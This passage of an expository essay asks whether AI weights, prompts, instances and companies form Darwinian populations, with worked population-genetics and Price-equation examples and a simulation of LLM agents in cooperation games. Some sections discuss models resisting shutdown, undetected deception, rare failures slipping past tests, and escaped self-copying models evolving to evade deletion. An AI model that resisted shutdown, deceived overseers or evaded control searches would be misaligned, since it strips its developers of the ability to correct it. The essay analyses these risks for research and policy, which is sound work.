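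A standard model from population genetics shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose there are N companies, and one of them has a new method. At each step a company picked at random fails, and a new one replaces it by copying the method of an existing company. Companies with the new method are r times as likely to be copied as the others. The chance that the new method eventually takes over is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

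Among N companies, a method with no advantage has a 1/N chance of taking over. With five companies, an advantage of 10 percent (r = 1.1) raises that chance from 20 to 24 percent. With a thousand companies, the same advantage raises it from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. The better method usually dies out in both cases, but in the larger population it is about ninety times as likely to take over as a method with no advantage.

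Long success does not rule out luck either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand. The chance that a pair is still playing after t tosses is roughly

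√(2/(πt))

so a game a hundred times as long still has about a tenth as many survivors. Alchian concludes that the age of a firm tells us nothing about its merits until we know how many firms started out and what risks they took. For AI, that means counting the developers who tried a method and failed, as well as the famous ones who tried it and did not.

Even if a company succeeds on merit, it is hard to tell which of its methods caused its success. Suppose five developers each decide by coin toss whether to adopt each of forty practices. The chance that the two most successful companies adopt a particular practice and the other three don't is 1 in 32. The chance that this happens with at least one of the forty is about 72 percent. An observer would therefore probably find a practice that seems to explain the two companies' success, and rivals might copy it.

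### Growth and persistence without reproduction

Some philosophers of biology deny that selection requires reproduction. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), Frédéric Bouchard proposes to assess fitness by how well lineages persist, partly because of clonal plants such as his favorite example, the quaking aspen. An aspen can reproduce by seed, but it can also send out underground runners that come up as new trunks. The trunks stay connected and share nutrients, so what looks like a forest may be a single tree. The largest is thought to cover more than 100 acres. Such a tree has done well, although it may have grown for thousands of years instead of reproducing. An AI developer that grows from one office to fifty could be fit in the same sense.

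Hodgson and Knudsen also allow for selection without copying, which they call subset selection. They compare it to choosing apples from a fruit stall, where the apples in the bag are the same ones that were on the stall. But subset selection can only remove things. Papale (2020) raises this objection to Bouchard in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, arguing that differences in persistence can explain why some traits become more common as the other members of a population disappear, but have trouble explaining how new adaptations build up. If nothing replaces the members that die, the population will probably go extinct before improvements can accumulate.

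Papale adds that the aspen is a poor example of selection without reproduction. A trunk that sends up new trunks is reproducing, even if the tree as a whole is only growing. Likewise, when a developer sets up a second training team that works like the first, its routines have multiplied although the number of companies has not changed. Growth is therefore a good way for methods to spread, but it multiplies the methods rather than the companies.

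Papale's version of Lewontin's conditions does not require parents and offspring. A population needs variation that affects fitness, and its present makeup must depend on its past makeup, which Papale calls memory. To produce adaptations, it must also replace the members it loses, by whatever means. He borrows an example from the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau, who imagines a machine that makes bacteria, records which kinds do best, and makes the next batch accordingly. The population adapts even though no bacterium has a parent. Investors could do something similar for AI if they watched which methods succeeded and funded new companies to use them.

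Doolittle and Inkpen (2018), in *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection*, argue that a pattern of interaction can be a unit of selection even when the partners change. Their slogan is "it's the song, not the singer". For example, an animal and its microbes together have too many parents to belong to a clear line of descent, because the microbes come from many sources, but the pattern of interaction among them can persist. A new AI developer also has many parents if it hires from several companies, uses a published architecture and runs the same tests as everyone else.

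The best candidate for a song in AI may be the cycle in which models bring in money, which buys computing power, which produces more models. This cycle could outlast every present company. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects* applies the idea to the cycles that carry nutrients around the Earth, which continually "recruit" organisms able to carry out their steps. Organisms may then evolve that could not have existed without the cycle. In AI, the steady supply of money and computing power could likewise allow methods to develop that nobody could otherwise afford to try.

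This might explain how a pattern that merely persists could contribute to something new, but it is hard to test. Nobody can rerun the Earth's history with a different nitrogen cycle, or the AI industry's without investors. Also, if all developers take part in the same cycle, it has no rival to outlast, so there is no selection among cycles. The idea would be more useful for comparing arrangements, such as selling access to models and giving the weights away while earning money from something else.

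These accounts are a good answer to the objection that companies do not reproduce. Methods can spread as companies grow, and an industry can preserve what worked without clear lines of descent between companies. The accounts do much less to address the problem that there are few companies. A developer may use a method in a hundred teams, but if all of them depend on the same investors, one bad year can eliminate them together. The teams are therefore closer to one trial than to a hundred as evidence of whether the method succeeded through merit or luck.

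## Whether human control of copying rules out natural selection

People, or programs that people run, do almost all the copying of weights, prompts and company methods. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans until they replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it. On that strict view, none of the candidates so far could be a unit of natural selection, however much they vary and however faithfully people copy them. But viruses evolve even though they rely on host cells to copy them.

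### Reproduction with outside machinery

A retrovirus such as HIV inserts its genetic sequence into a cell's DNA, and the cell then manufactures new virus particles. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, counts retroviruses among the clear cases of evolution even though the cell does the manufacturing. He calls such entities scaffolded reproducers, meaning that they depend on elaborate machinery outside themselves, whereas a bacterium carries its own.

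Weight files and prompts are scaffolded reproducers too, because they need computers, electricity and usually a person who wants another copy. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server would still need the server, so the main difference would be who decided to make the copy.

People can also be part of the scaffolding for living things, and the way they copy something can help determine what the unit is. Growers have propagated the champagne grape Pinot Meunier from cuttings for hundreds of years. It is a close relative of Pinot Noir with a mutation in one of the three cell layers at its growing tips, which makes the plant smaller and its grapes ripen earlier. Pollen and ovules come from a different layer, so the vine's seeds would not carry the mutation, but every cutting includes all three layers and preserves the mixture. Taking cuttings therefore maintains a unit that sexual reproduction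 would break up. Similarly, a firm that copies an agent whole, with its weights, prompt and saved notes, preserves a combination that is lost when someone downloads only the weights.

### Degrees of Darwinian population

Godfrey-Smith starts from a minimal idea of a Darwinian population, much like Lewontin's, and then asks how closely a given population resembles the clearest cases. Four of his criteria matter most for AI:

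- Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. It should be high but not perfect.
- Abundance of variation is how much the members differ in ways that could affect their success.
- Continuity is the extent to which small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness. Without it, a parent's success is a poor guide to the success of slightly different offspring, and gradual improvement is difficult.
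- Dependence on intrinsic character is the extent to which success comes from an individual's own features, such as the length of its limbs, and not from accidents such as a lightning strike.

He has others, including how much the members compete with one another, and says the list is incomplete. A population can meet the minimal conditions and still be a poor example. According to *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, for example, the cells in a body vary, pass on their features and multiply at different rates, but are not a paradigm Darwinian population.

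None of the four criteria concerns who does the copying. A breeder who keeps the calmest puppy is responding to an intrinsic feature of the puppy, so human choice does not by itself make success an accident. If the breeder instead keeps whichever puppy the neighbor's child has named, that puppy's success is closer to an accident, like the lightning strike.

The scores below are rough judgments based on the evidence about each candidate, not measurements.

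| Candidate | Fidelity of heredity | Abundance of variation | Continuity | Dependence on intrinsic character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High: copies are exact, and fine-tunes keep most traits | Medium: there are many public fine-tunes but few leading base models | Medium: similar files behave alike, but the slightly worse of two may find few users | Medium: quality matters, but so do price and existing contracts |
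| Instances | Low: new conversations start from the same file, whatever happened in earlier ones | High: conversations differ, and so do the model's random choices | Low: most differences leave no descendants, so there are no small gains to build on | Low: an instance often ends because its user has finished |
| Prompts | High: text copies exactly, although its effect may differ between models | High: anyone can rewrite a line | Low: one added sentence can change behavior a great deal | Medium: the wording matters, but so does the model that runs it |
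| Training-data traits | Low between unrelated models, medium between related ones | Medium: sources differ, but blending makes the resulting models more alike | Medium: more examples tend to strengthen a trait by degrees | Low: a trait can spread because it comes with useful text |
| Companies | Low: rivals copy routines badly, and managers rewrite them | Low: only a few companies develop leading models | Unclear: there are too few companies to compare small changes | Medium: methods matter, but so do luck and investors |

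Weights and prompts come closest to the clear cases. Prompts would score higher on the last criterion in the simulated market, where every agent had the same weights. The lowest scores have little to do with human control. Instances would still lack heredity if computers started them without human instruction, and there would still be only a few large AI companies.

Human control does matter in other ways. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a paper by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, points out that engineers can replace a whole design instead of changing it in small steps. They also share improvements across lineages, which mixes lines of descent and reduces the scope for natural selection.

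Boudry and Friederich also ask whether new variants of AI will come from copying errors or from designers. For weights, a rough calculation suggests that nearly all the useful variation must come from deliberate changes such as fine-tuning. They cite a mutation rate for complex cells of at most about one in ten billion base pairs per generation. If a computer miscopied bits at that rate, a copy of a model with seven billion 16-bit weights would have about eleven wrong bits out of 112 billion, and software can detect and correct such errors.

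### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to show that AI is subject to natural selection, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only when selection is blind. Dogs also vary, inherit their traits and breed at different rates, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

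For Boudry and Friederich, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

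People can direct variation by designing what to try, and they can guide selection by deciding what to keep. Boudry and Friederich think guiding selection matters more. Suppose half the models in a population shut down on request and half resist. If a developer makes four copies of each compliant model for every copy of a resistant one, compliant models rise to 80 percent of the next generation. Now suppose the same population is on an open network where people try to delete every copy they find, and resistant models leave four copies for every one that compliant models leave. Compliant models then fall to 20 percent. The unit of selection is the weight file in both cases, and the variation and heredity are the same, but a different selector favors a different trait.

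A bred population therefore still has units of selection. Boudry and Friederich concede that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating breeders into copying them by making the dogs cute, but they find this description gratuitous because the breeders' taste already explains the floppy ears. That is a good reason not to describe genes as manipulators, but it is still worth asking which genes spread. If a gene for deafness lay next to one for floppy ears, breeders might spread both, and nobody could predict the spread of the deafness gene from the breeders' taste alone.

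*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the related point that we can always define "Darwinian" to fit cultural change, and that what matters is whether the description is useful. A Darwinian description of bred AI is most useful when the result differs from what anyone wanted, as when charging for tokens ruined the arithmetic in the simulated market.

### Breeders and ecosystems

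*Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, draws nearly the same distinction under different names. The paper, by biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels, separates breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses two examples from Müller and colleagues. Tierra is a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs succeed, and parasites have evolved there. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose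 the tests, so the agents are still under domestication. The unit of selection is a program in both systems, and the disagreement is about who or what does the selecting.

Boudry later condensed the essay into a commentary for *PNAS*, where he answers an objection that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter a model with open weights, and many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry points out that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He therefore expects varied selectors to make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

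This argument works only for preferences that differ between selectors. Suppose one user wants a model for code, another for poetry and a third for recipes, but all of them slightly prefer the version that flatters them. Their different needs pull the population in different directions, while their shared preference makes every branch more flattering, even though no user set out to produce flattering models. Darwin called this kind of breeding "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

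Whether to explain copying by people's purposes or by selection may depend on the scale. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Darwinism and cultural change*, observes that different patterns of explanation become relevant at different "grains" of analysis. One person's wishes explain one download, but a trend across a million downloads may be one that none of the downloaders intended.

Different selectors can also act on different units. Müller and colleagues argue that a firm may select for docility while the platforms that use its models select for engagement or for evading filters. The firm chooses among weight files, but a platform that cannot alter the weights can still choose among prompts and personas. A model selected for good behavior may therefore end up running prompts that people selected for something else. Boudry objects that the resulting harm would come from human aims such as profit,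 as it does with cigarettes. This is true, but it concerns who is responsible for the harm, and the prompts would still be the units of selection.

### Breeding a trait without losing control

Müller and colleagues have another reason to doubt the comparison with animals. A figure from their paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts animal traits that don't affect people's control of the animals' reproduction with the cognitive capacity that developers want from AI. A more capable model might be better at escaping human control, whereas giving more milk doesn't help cattle escape.

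The equation for correlated traits in the simulated market also applies here, with an extra term because people select for controllability, c, as well as for capability, k:

Δc̄ = G_cc β_c + G_ck β_k

As before, β is the strength of selection on a trait. G_cc is the heritable variance in controllability, and G_ck is its covariance with capability. If more capable models are harder to control, G_ck is negative, and controllability increases only if direct selection for it is strong enough to outweigh the effect of selection for capability.

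Boudry thinks there is little to compensate for, since chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess, so they hardly varied in their ability to escape control. The example shows that G_ck can be close to zero for a narrow skill, but not what it is for agents that write code and use other people's computers. Boudry and Friederich's example of dogs is better, because breeders selected directly for obedience, as AI developers also do.

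Developers can select for obedience only as well as they can test for it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000. It has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 test conversations without failing, but over ten million conversations with the public it would fail about 1,000 times. The same test would almost certainly catch a model that failed once in a hundred conversations. Selection by developers can therefore remove common failures and leave rare ones almost untouched.

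Boudry answers that people bred dogs by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is a fair defense of calling the process domestication, but a single AI model, unlike a single dog, could repeat a rare mistake in a million households.

### What a deployed model has at stake

Boudry argues from a comparison with genes that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone. A moth with a deceptive pattern on its wings does not know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes have "interests" in a minimal sense, because they become more common if the pattern works. Boudry sees no such feedback for a language model, so he regards its deception as only apparent.

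That fits single instances, but developers' decisions can supply the missing feedback for weight files and behavioral traits. Boudry describes a case in his longer essay. When a model appears to deceive people, he writes, laboratories retrain it and select against the behavior in later releases, so the fitness consequences seem negative. But a behavior can have negative consequences for fitness only if propagation depends on it. The two statements are consistent only if the first is about instances and the second is about something that persists from one release to the next.

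The feedback that Boudry describes probably makes noticed deception less common, but it does not protect against deception that nobody notices, because developers cannot respond to it.

A model could also become deceptive without any selection for deceptiveness. Some writers worry that a model aware of how people select models might hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain its selfishness. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptiveness to build up over many generations. Similarly, Müller and colleagues do not attribute the self-copying seen in the tests to evolution, but they think this ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

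If natural selection did begin, attempts at control would become one of the selection pressures. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotics, which favor resistant bacteria unless they kill them all. An incomplete search for rogue weight files would likewise leave behind the copies that were best at avoiding searches. Boudry agrees, but expects a long arms race like the one over computer viruses. Boudry and Friederich say that most computer viruses lack a source of variation, so a model that could alter its copies might be harder to control.

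An escaped population would also start with the traits people had bred into it. *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication has made some species extremely abundant while limiting their ability to thrive without people. Escaped models might have the same weakness if, for example, they could not pay for computing power.

### When a system becomes a lineage

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems would be more useful if regulators could tell when a system was passing from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to assess whether a system can:

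- create copies or new instances on its own;
- preserve prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code in heritable form;
- vary them, for instance by rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
- face selection through rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales or evasion;
- reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or other means.

They would also make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memory states, adapters and merges. Such records would show which text descended from which, something nobody knows for the spiral personas.

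Their example of an urgent case is an agent called Continual Harness, which improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. A single run has inheritance and variation but no population, however much the agent changes. Selection among such agents could begin only if people or programs made several of them and some left more successors than others.

Despite the title, Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. They propose six limits. Two prohibit unsupervised deployment and autonomous acquisition of cloud computing. The other four are safeguards: signed agent variants that can be revoked, execution in an isolated environment, independent logging of risky tool use, and shutdown tests specified in advance. One possible numerical measure is r from the calculation about personas, here the number of copies each copy makes without anyone's approval.

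### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Selection would not necessarily be blind if AI systems escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution according to explicit criteria. Lo and Zhao's theoretical paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (draft of November 2026) compares how fast a population adapts with and without such direction.

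Their model has a large population that reproduces asexually. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, the first with probability p. Each individual chooses one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the state reproduce, leaving m offspring each. A lineage's inherited behavior, f, is the share of its members that choose the action suited to the first state. Its expected growth rate is

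I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time the other state occurred. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f its growth regret:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For example, if p is 0.7 and f is 0.5, the regret is about 0.082 per generation. After 50 generations, a lineage with f = 0.7 would typically have grown about 60 times as much as one with f = 0.5.

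Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behavior is fixed, and the population adapts only because some lineages outgrow others. This can take a very long time if the best behavior starts out rare. In the same example, a lineage with f = 0.7 needs about 84 generations to make up half the population if it begins as one individual in a thousand, and about 168 if it begins as one in a million. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals choose how many variants of themselves to generate, evaluate them, and keep the best for further learning.

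Lo and Zhao prove that if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Trying more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. Even in the most favorable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log n for n variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

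The ranking is not very surprising, since each mechanism adds something to the one before it. The model is also much simpler than AI development. It reduces behavior to one number, and success depends directly on the environment, with no customers or developers in between.

In the model, if directed variation lets every lineage learn the best behavior, the lineages become alike and selection among them causes little further change. Most of the change in the Price equation then comes from differences between parents and offspring. But choosing the best of n variants is also selection. It acts on candidate changes, most of which leave no descendants, and whatever evaluates the candidates does the selecting.

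Lo and Zhao see a resemblance to evolution in the search that OpenAI announced in September 2026. About 10,000 agents worked on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. The search kept and passed on the findings more than the agents.

An agent that controls its own variation may still have the wrong evaluator. Suppose the evaluator rewards f = 0.5 when the best behavior is f = 0.7. The agent's score improves until f reaches 0.5, where the score is perfect, but its growth per generation is still 0.082 lower than it would be at 0.7. Trying more variants only gets the agent to 0.5 sooner. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but a lineage with a correct evaluator might need dozens of generations to replace the others.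 A developer who noticed the error could change the evaluator before the next generation.

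## Selection at several levels at once

A trait can help every instance that carries it and still become rarer, if most of those instances belong to a company that is shrinking relative to its competitors. To work out what selection favors overall, we have to combine selection among instances with selection among companies. The standard tool for this is the Price equation, which George Price devised in the early 1970s.

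### The Price equation

In the example of the pause pledges, the equation separated selection among companies from changes in the companies' own policies. Its general form compares any population with a later one descended from it:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is the number of descendants it has in the later population, and Δz is its descendants' average trait value minus its own. E and the bars stand for averages over the earlier population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from the earlier population to the later one. The covariance Cov(w, z) equals E(wz) − w̄z̄ and is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants.

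We derive the equation by counting each individual once for every descendant it leaves. The later population's average is then E[w(z + Δz)]/w̄, and subtracting z̄ gives the selection term and the imperfect-inheritance term.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains how to apply the equation to itself. If the individuals in it are groups, Δz becomes the change in a group's average, and the same equation can split that change in turn. Substituting the result gives

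Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Cov_g(w, z)]/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

W is a group's average fitness, Z is its average trait value, and Cov_g is the covariance among the members of one group. The first term measures selection between groups, the second measures selection within them, and the third measures imperfect inheritance. Harré applies the first two terms to organizations, where the groups might be departments, teams or firms.

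### Two companies with 200 instances

Suppose companies X and Y each run 100 instances, each with its own prompt. When a company starts a new instance from an existing one, it copies the prompt exactly. Some prompts make an instance engagement-seeking, meaning it tries to keep users talking. The copying rate is the average number of instances next month per current instance.

| | Company X | Company Y | Both |
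|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking instances now | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Copying rate with the trait | 0.96 | 1.44 | |
| Copying rate without it | 0.80 | 1.20 | |
| Engagement-seeking instances next month | 76.8 of 92.8 | 28.8 of 124.8 | 105.6 of 217.6 |
| Share with the trait | 80% to 82.8% | 20% to 23.1% | 50% to 48.5% |

Engagement-seeking raises the copying rate by a fifth in both companies, X and Y, so the share of engagement-seeking instances rises in each. The overall share falls because Y has fewer such instances and is growing while X shrinks. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

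Average fitness is 0.928 in X, 1.248 in Y and 1.088 overall. X's share of the trait is 0.3 above the overall average and its fitness is 0.16 below, while Y differs by the same amounts in the opposite directions. The between-company term is therefore

−(0.3 × 0.16)/1.088 ≈ −0.044

Within a company, the covariance is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in copying rates. That comes to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.0256 in X and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.0384 in Y. The within-company term is the average of the two divided by overall fitness:

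0.032/1.088 ≈ +0.029

The third term is zero because the copies are exact. The sum is about −0.015, which is the fall from 50 to 48.5 percent.

If the copying rates stay the same, the trait's share falls for three months, to about 46.8 percent, and then recovers, passing 50 percent in the seventh month. By then Y has about nine-tenths of the instances, so the trait's advantage within Y matters more than the difference between the companies. The Price equation describes each month exactly, but predicting the next month requires an assumption about the copying rates.

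The equation also assumes that every member of the later population has an ancestor in the earlier one, which is not true of an instance with a newly written prompt. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to allow for such newcomers, and Frank gives a simplified version. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the later population and have an average trait value of z*, the total change is (1 − p) times the ordinary change plus p(z* − z̄). Suppose a tenth of next month's instances are newcomers and 90 percent of them are engagement-seeking. The share of engagement-seeking instances then rises to about 52.7 percent, although selection among the existing instances still works against the trait.

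### By-products and contextual analysis

Some critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, dismiss the Price equation as a tautology. One group of critics compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank had also called it a tautology, but he thinks writing the same quantity in another form can reveal something about it. That is a good defense of the equation as bookkeeping, but we need other evidence to find out what caused the numbers in it.

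For example, suppose Y loses its advantage, so that both companies copy engagement-seeking instances at a rate of 0.96 and others at 0.80. An instance's prospects then no longer depend on which company runs it. X still shrinks less than Y, but only because a larger share of its instances are engagement-seeking. The between-company term is nonetheless +0.016 out of a total change of +0.045, so more than a third of the change looks like the result of selection between companies.

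Contextual analysis is a rival method that tries to remove such by-products. It fits a regression, which *Multi-level selection in biology* (2013) gives in essentially this form:

w = a + β₁z + β₂Z + e

Here a is a constant and e is the part of fitness that the regression does not explain. β₁ measures how fitness varies with an individual's own trait among individuals whose groups have the same average. β₂ measures how fitness varies with the group's average among individuals with the same trait value. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* used this method to study aggressive mating. It counted group selection only if the average aggression in a male's pool helped explain his fitness after controlling for his own aggression.

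We can compare the two methods by substituting the regression into the covariance:

Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z)

Contextual analysis attributes the first part to individuals and the second to groups. In the same notation, the between-group part of the Price equation is (β₁ + β₂)Var(Z). The two methods' results for groups therefore differ by β₁Var(Z), which is the effect of members' own traits on the differences between groups. They are equal only if β₁ is zero or all the groups have the same average trait value.

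| Contribution to the change in the trait | Original rates | Same rates in both companies | Each company limited to 100 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, between companies | −0.044 | +0.016 | 0 |
| Price, within companies | +0.029 | +0.029 | +0.029 |
| Contextual, company average | −0.061 | 0 | −0.016 |
| Contextual, individual trait | +0.046 | +0.045 | +0.046 |

When the rates are the same in both companies, contextual analysis gives the more sensible answer, since the company makes no difference. The last column is harder to interpret. It assumes that each company always has 100 places and that engagement-seeking instances are still 1.2 times as likely as others to be copied into a place. Neither company grows, so the Price equation shows no selection between them. Contextual analysis shows some, because an engagement-seeking instance faces more strong competitors in X than in Y. Biologists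 call this soft selection. The effect is real, but calling it selection between companies seems odd when both stay the same size.

Contextual analysis doesn't identify the cause in the original example either. β₂ is about −0.73, which would suggest that engagement-seeking neighbors slow an instance's spread, but Y might be growing because its electricity is cheap. With only two companies, no regression can separate the effect of the average trait from the effects of other differences between them.

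The group's trait also doesn't have to be an average. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* used features of each group's whole social network, from 19 years of data. A comparable trait for a team of AI agents might be how often they check one another's work.

The philosopher Samir Okasha sees contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation. Frank thinks this makes no sense, because the regression only breaks down a covariance that the equation already contains. He is right about the algebra, but the choice still matters to anyone who wants to intervene. Moving an instance from X to Y would improve its prospects with the original rates but not with the same rates in both companies, although the Price equation has a between-company term in both cases. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, Martins and Nomura (2026) likewise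 hold that the causal meaning of such a split depends on the process that produced the data.

A similar dispute concerns kin selection, which explains altruism by the benefits it brings to relatives who carry the same genes. *Price's equation made clear* treats kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process, and the long debate between them as largely pointless. But of the 68 studies in the review that discussed equivalence, only 12 affirmed it without qualification.

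Martins and Nomura also distinguish two meanings of multilevel selection. In the first, we count individuals, and groups matter as the surroundings in which individuals do well or badly. In the second, we count the groups themselves, which must differ in how well they survive or how often they produce new groups. The example of X and Y is of the first kind, since the same two companies exist at the start and at the end.

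### Agents in groups of 4 and 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this first kind of selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three commercial language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. They requested either a Collective strategy, with words such as "altruistic" in the prompt, or a Selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". Each model then turned its strategies into code, and the programs played the games.

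The three games each lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player keeps or contributes one unit, and all players split double the total contributions equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much. Players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and they could not communicate.

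The population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation the program placed them in random groups of 4 or 64 until each had played at least four games. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^−(v − u))

where u is the user's own payoff and v is the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A user therefore copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible advantage 73 percent of the time. The model and the attitude also each had a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random. Anyone whose model or attitude changed received a new strategy from the matching set.

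Willis and colleagues ran each version 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare in the table is 0 percent for the lowest total payoff the players could have earned and 100 percent for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
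| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Cooperation did much worse in large groups. Willis and colleagues think group selection likely explains why Collective users remained common in the public goods and common pool games with groups of four. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of Collective users, and if such groups earn much more than others, the attitude can spread even though its holders earn less than the other members of mixed groups.

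The Price equation allows a rough check of this explanation. Consider one round of the public goods game in which half the population always contributes and the other half never does. If payoff is fitness and groups of size n form at random, the two terms, before dividing by average fitness, are

between groups: +1/(4n)

within groups: −(n − 1)/(4n)

The effects of selection between and within groups are about +0.06 and −0.19 for groups of four, and +0.004 and −0.25 for groups of 64. Selection between groups is 16 times as strong in the smaller groups because their makeup varies more. But even there, selection within groups is three times as strong as selection between them, so players who always contributed would still die out. Random grouping is therefore not enough to explain the result.

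Repeated play probably accounts for much of the difference. Many of the strategies cooperated only if enough other players had cooperated in the previous round, and one player has far more influence on whether enough do so in a group of four than in a group of 64. A contributor in a group of four also gets back half a unit for each unit contributed, compared with about 0.03 units in a group of 64.

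Another test in the paper supports the same conclusion. Willis and colleagues reasoned that multilevel selection acts on the effects of lucky groupings, and that playing more games per generation averages these effects out. But when they raised the number of games from 4 to 16, the results hardly changed. The Collective share in the public goods game with groups of four was still 40 percent.

Random changes alone would keep the two attitudes at about 50 percent each, so even that 40 percent does not show that selection favored the Collective attitude. Selection favored Collective users only in the common pool game with groups of four, and only slightly. The attitude also did not fully predict behavior, since Gemini's Selfish strategies often cooperated. They made up 41 percent of the population in that same game, where welfare was highest.

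The experiment is better evidence that group size changes what selection among users favors. The users passed on a model and an attitude, while the groups broke up after each game and left no successors. Large groups still carried the greater risk when Willis and colleagues varied the strength of selection. They acknowledge that their users had no brand loyalty or switching costs, and that real agents may be able to communicate.

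Cooperators might do better if they were grouped with other cooperators. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that grouping similar individuals together leaves less variation within each group for selection to act on. Groups may have to be very small for this to happen by chance. In *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, selection between groups outweighed selection within them only when groups averaged fewer than about 1.5 members. An AI company could get the same effect in larger groups by assigning agents with the same prompt to the same team.

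### How a group becomes an individual

For selection to act on groups in the second sense, groups must produce further groups that resemble them. This has happened several times in the history of life. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. In each of these events, which biologists call evolutionary transitions in individuality, parts that had reproduced independently came to reproduce as a whole. The parts can still reproduce in ways that harm the whole, as when a cell in an animal's body keeps dividing despite signals to stop and becomes a cancer.

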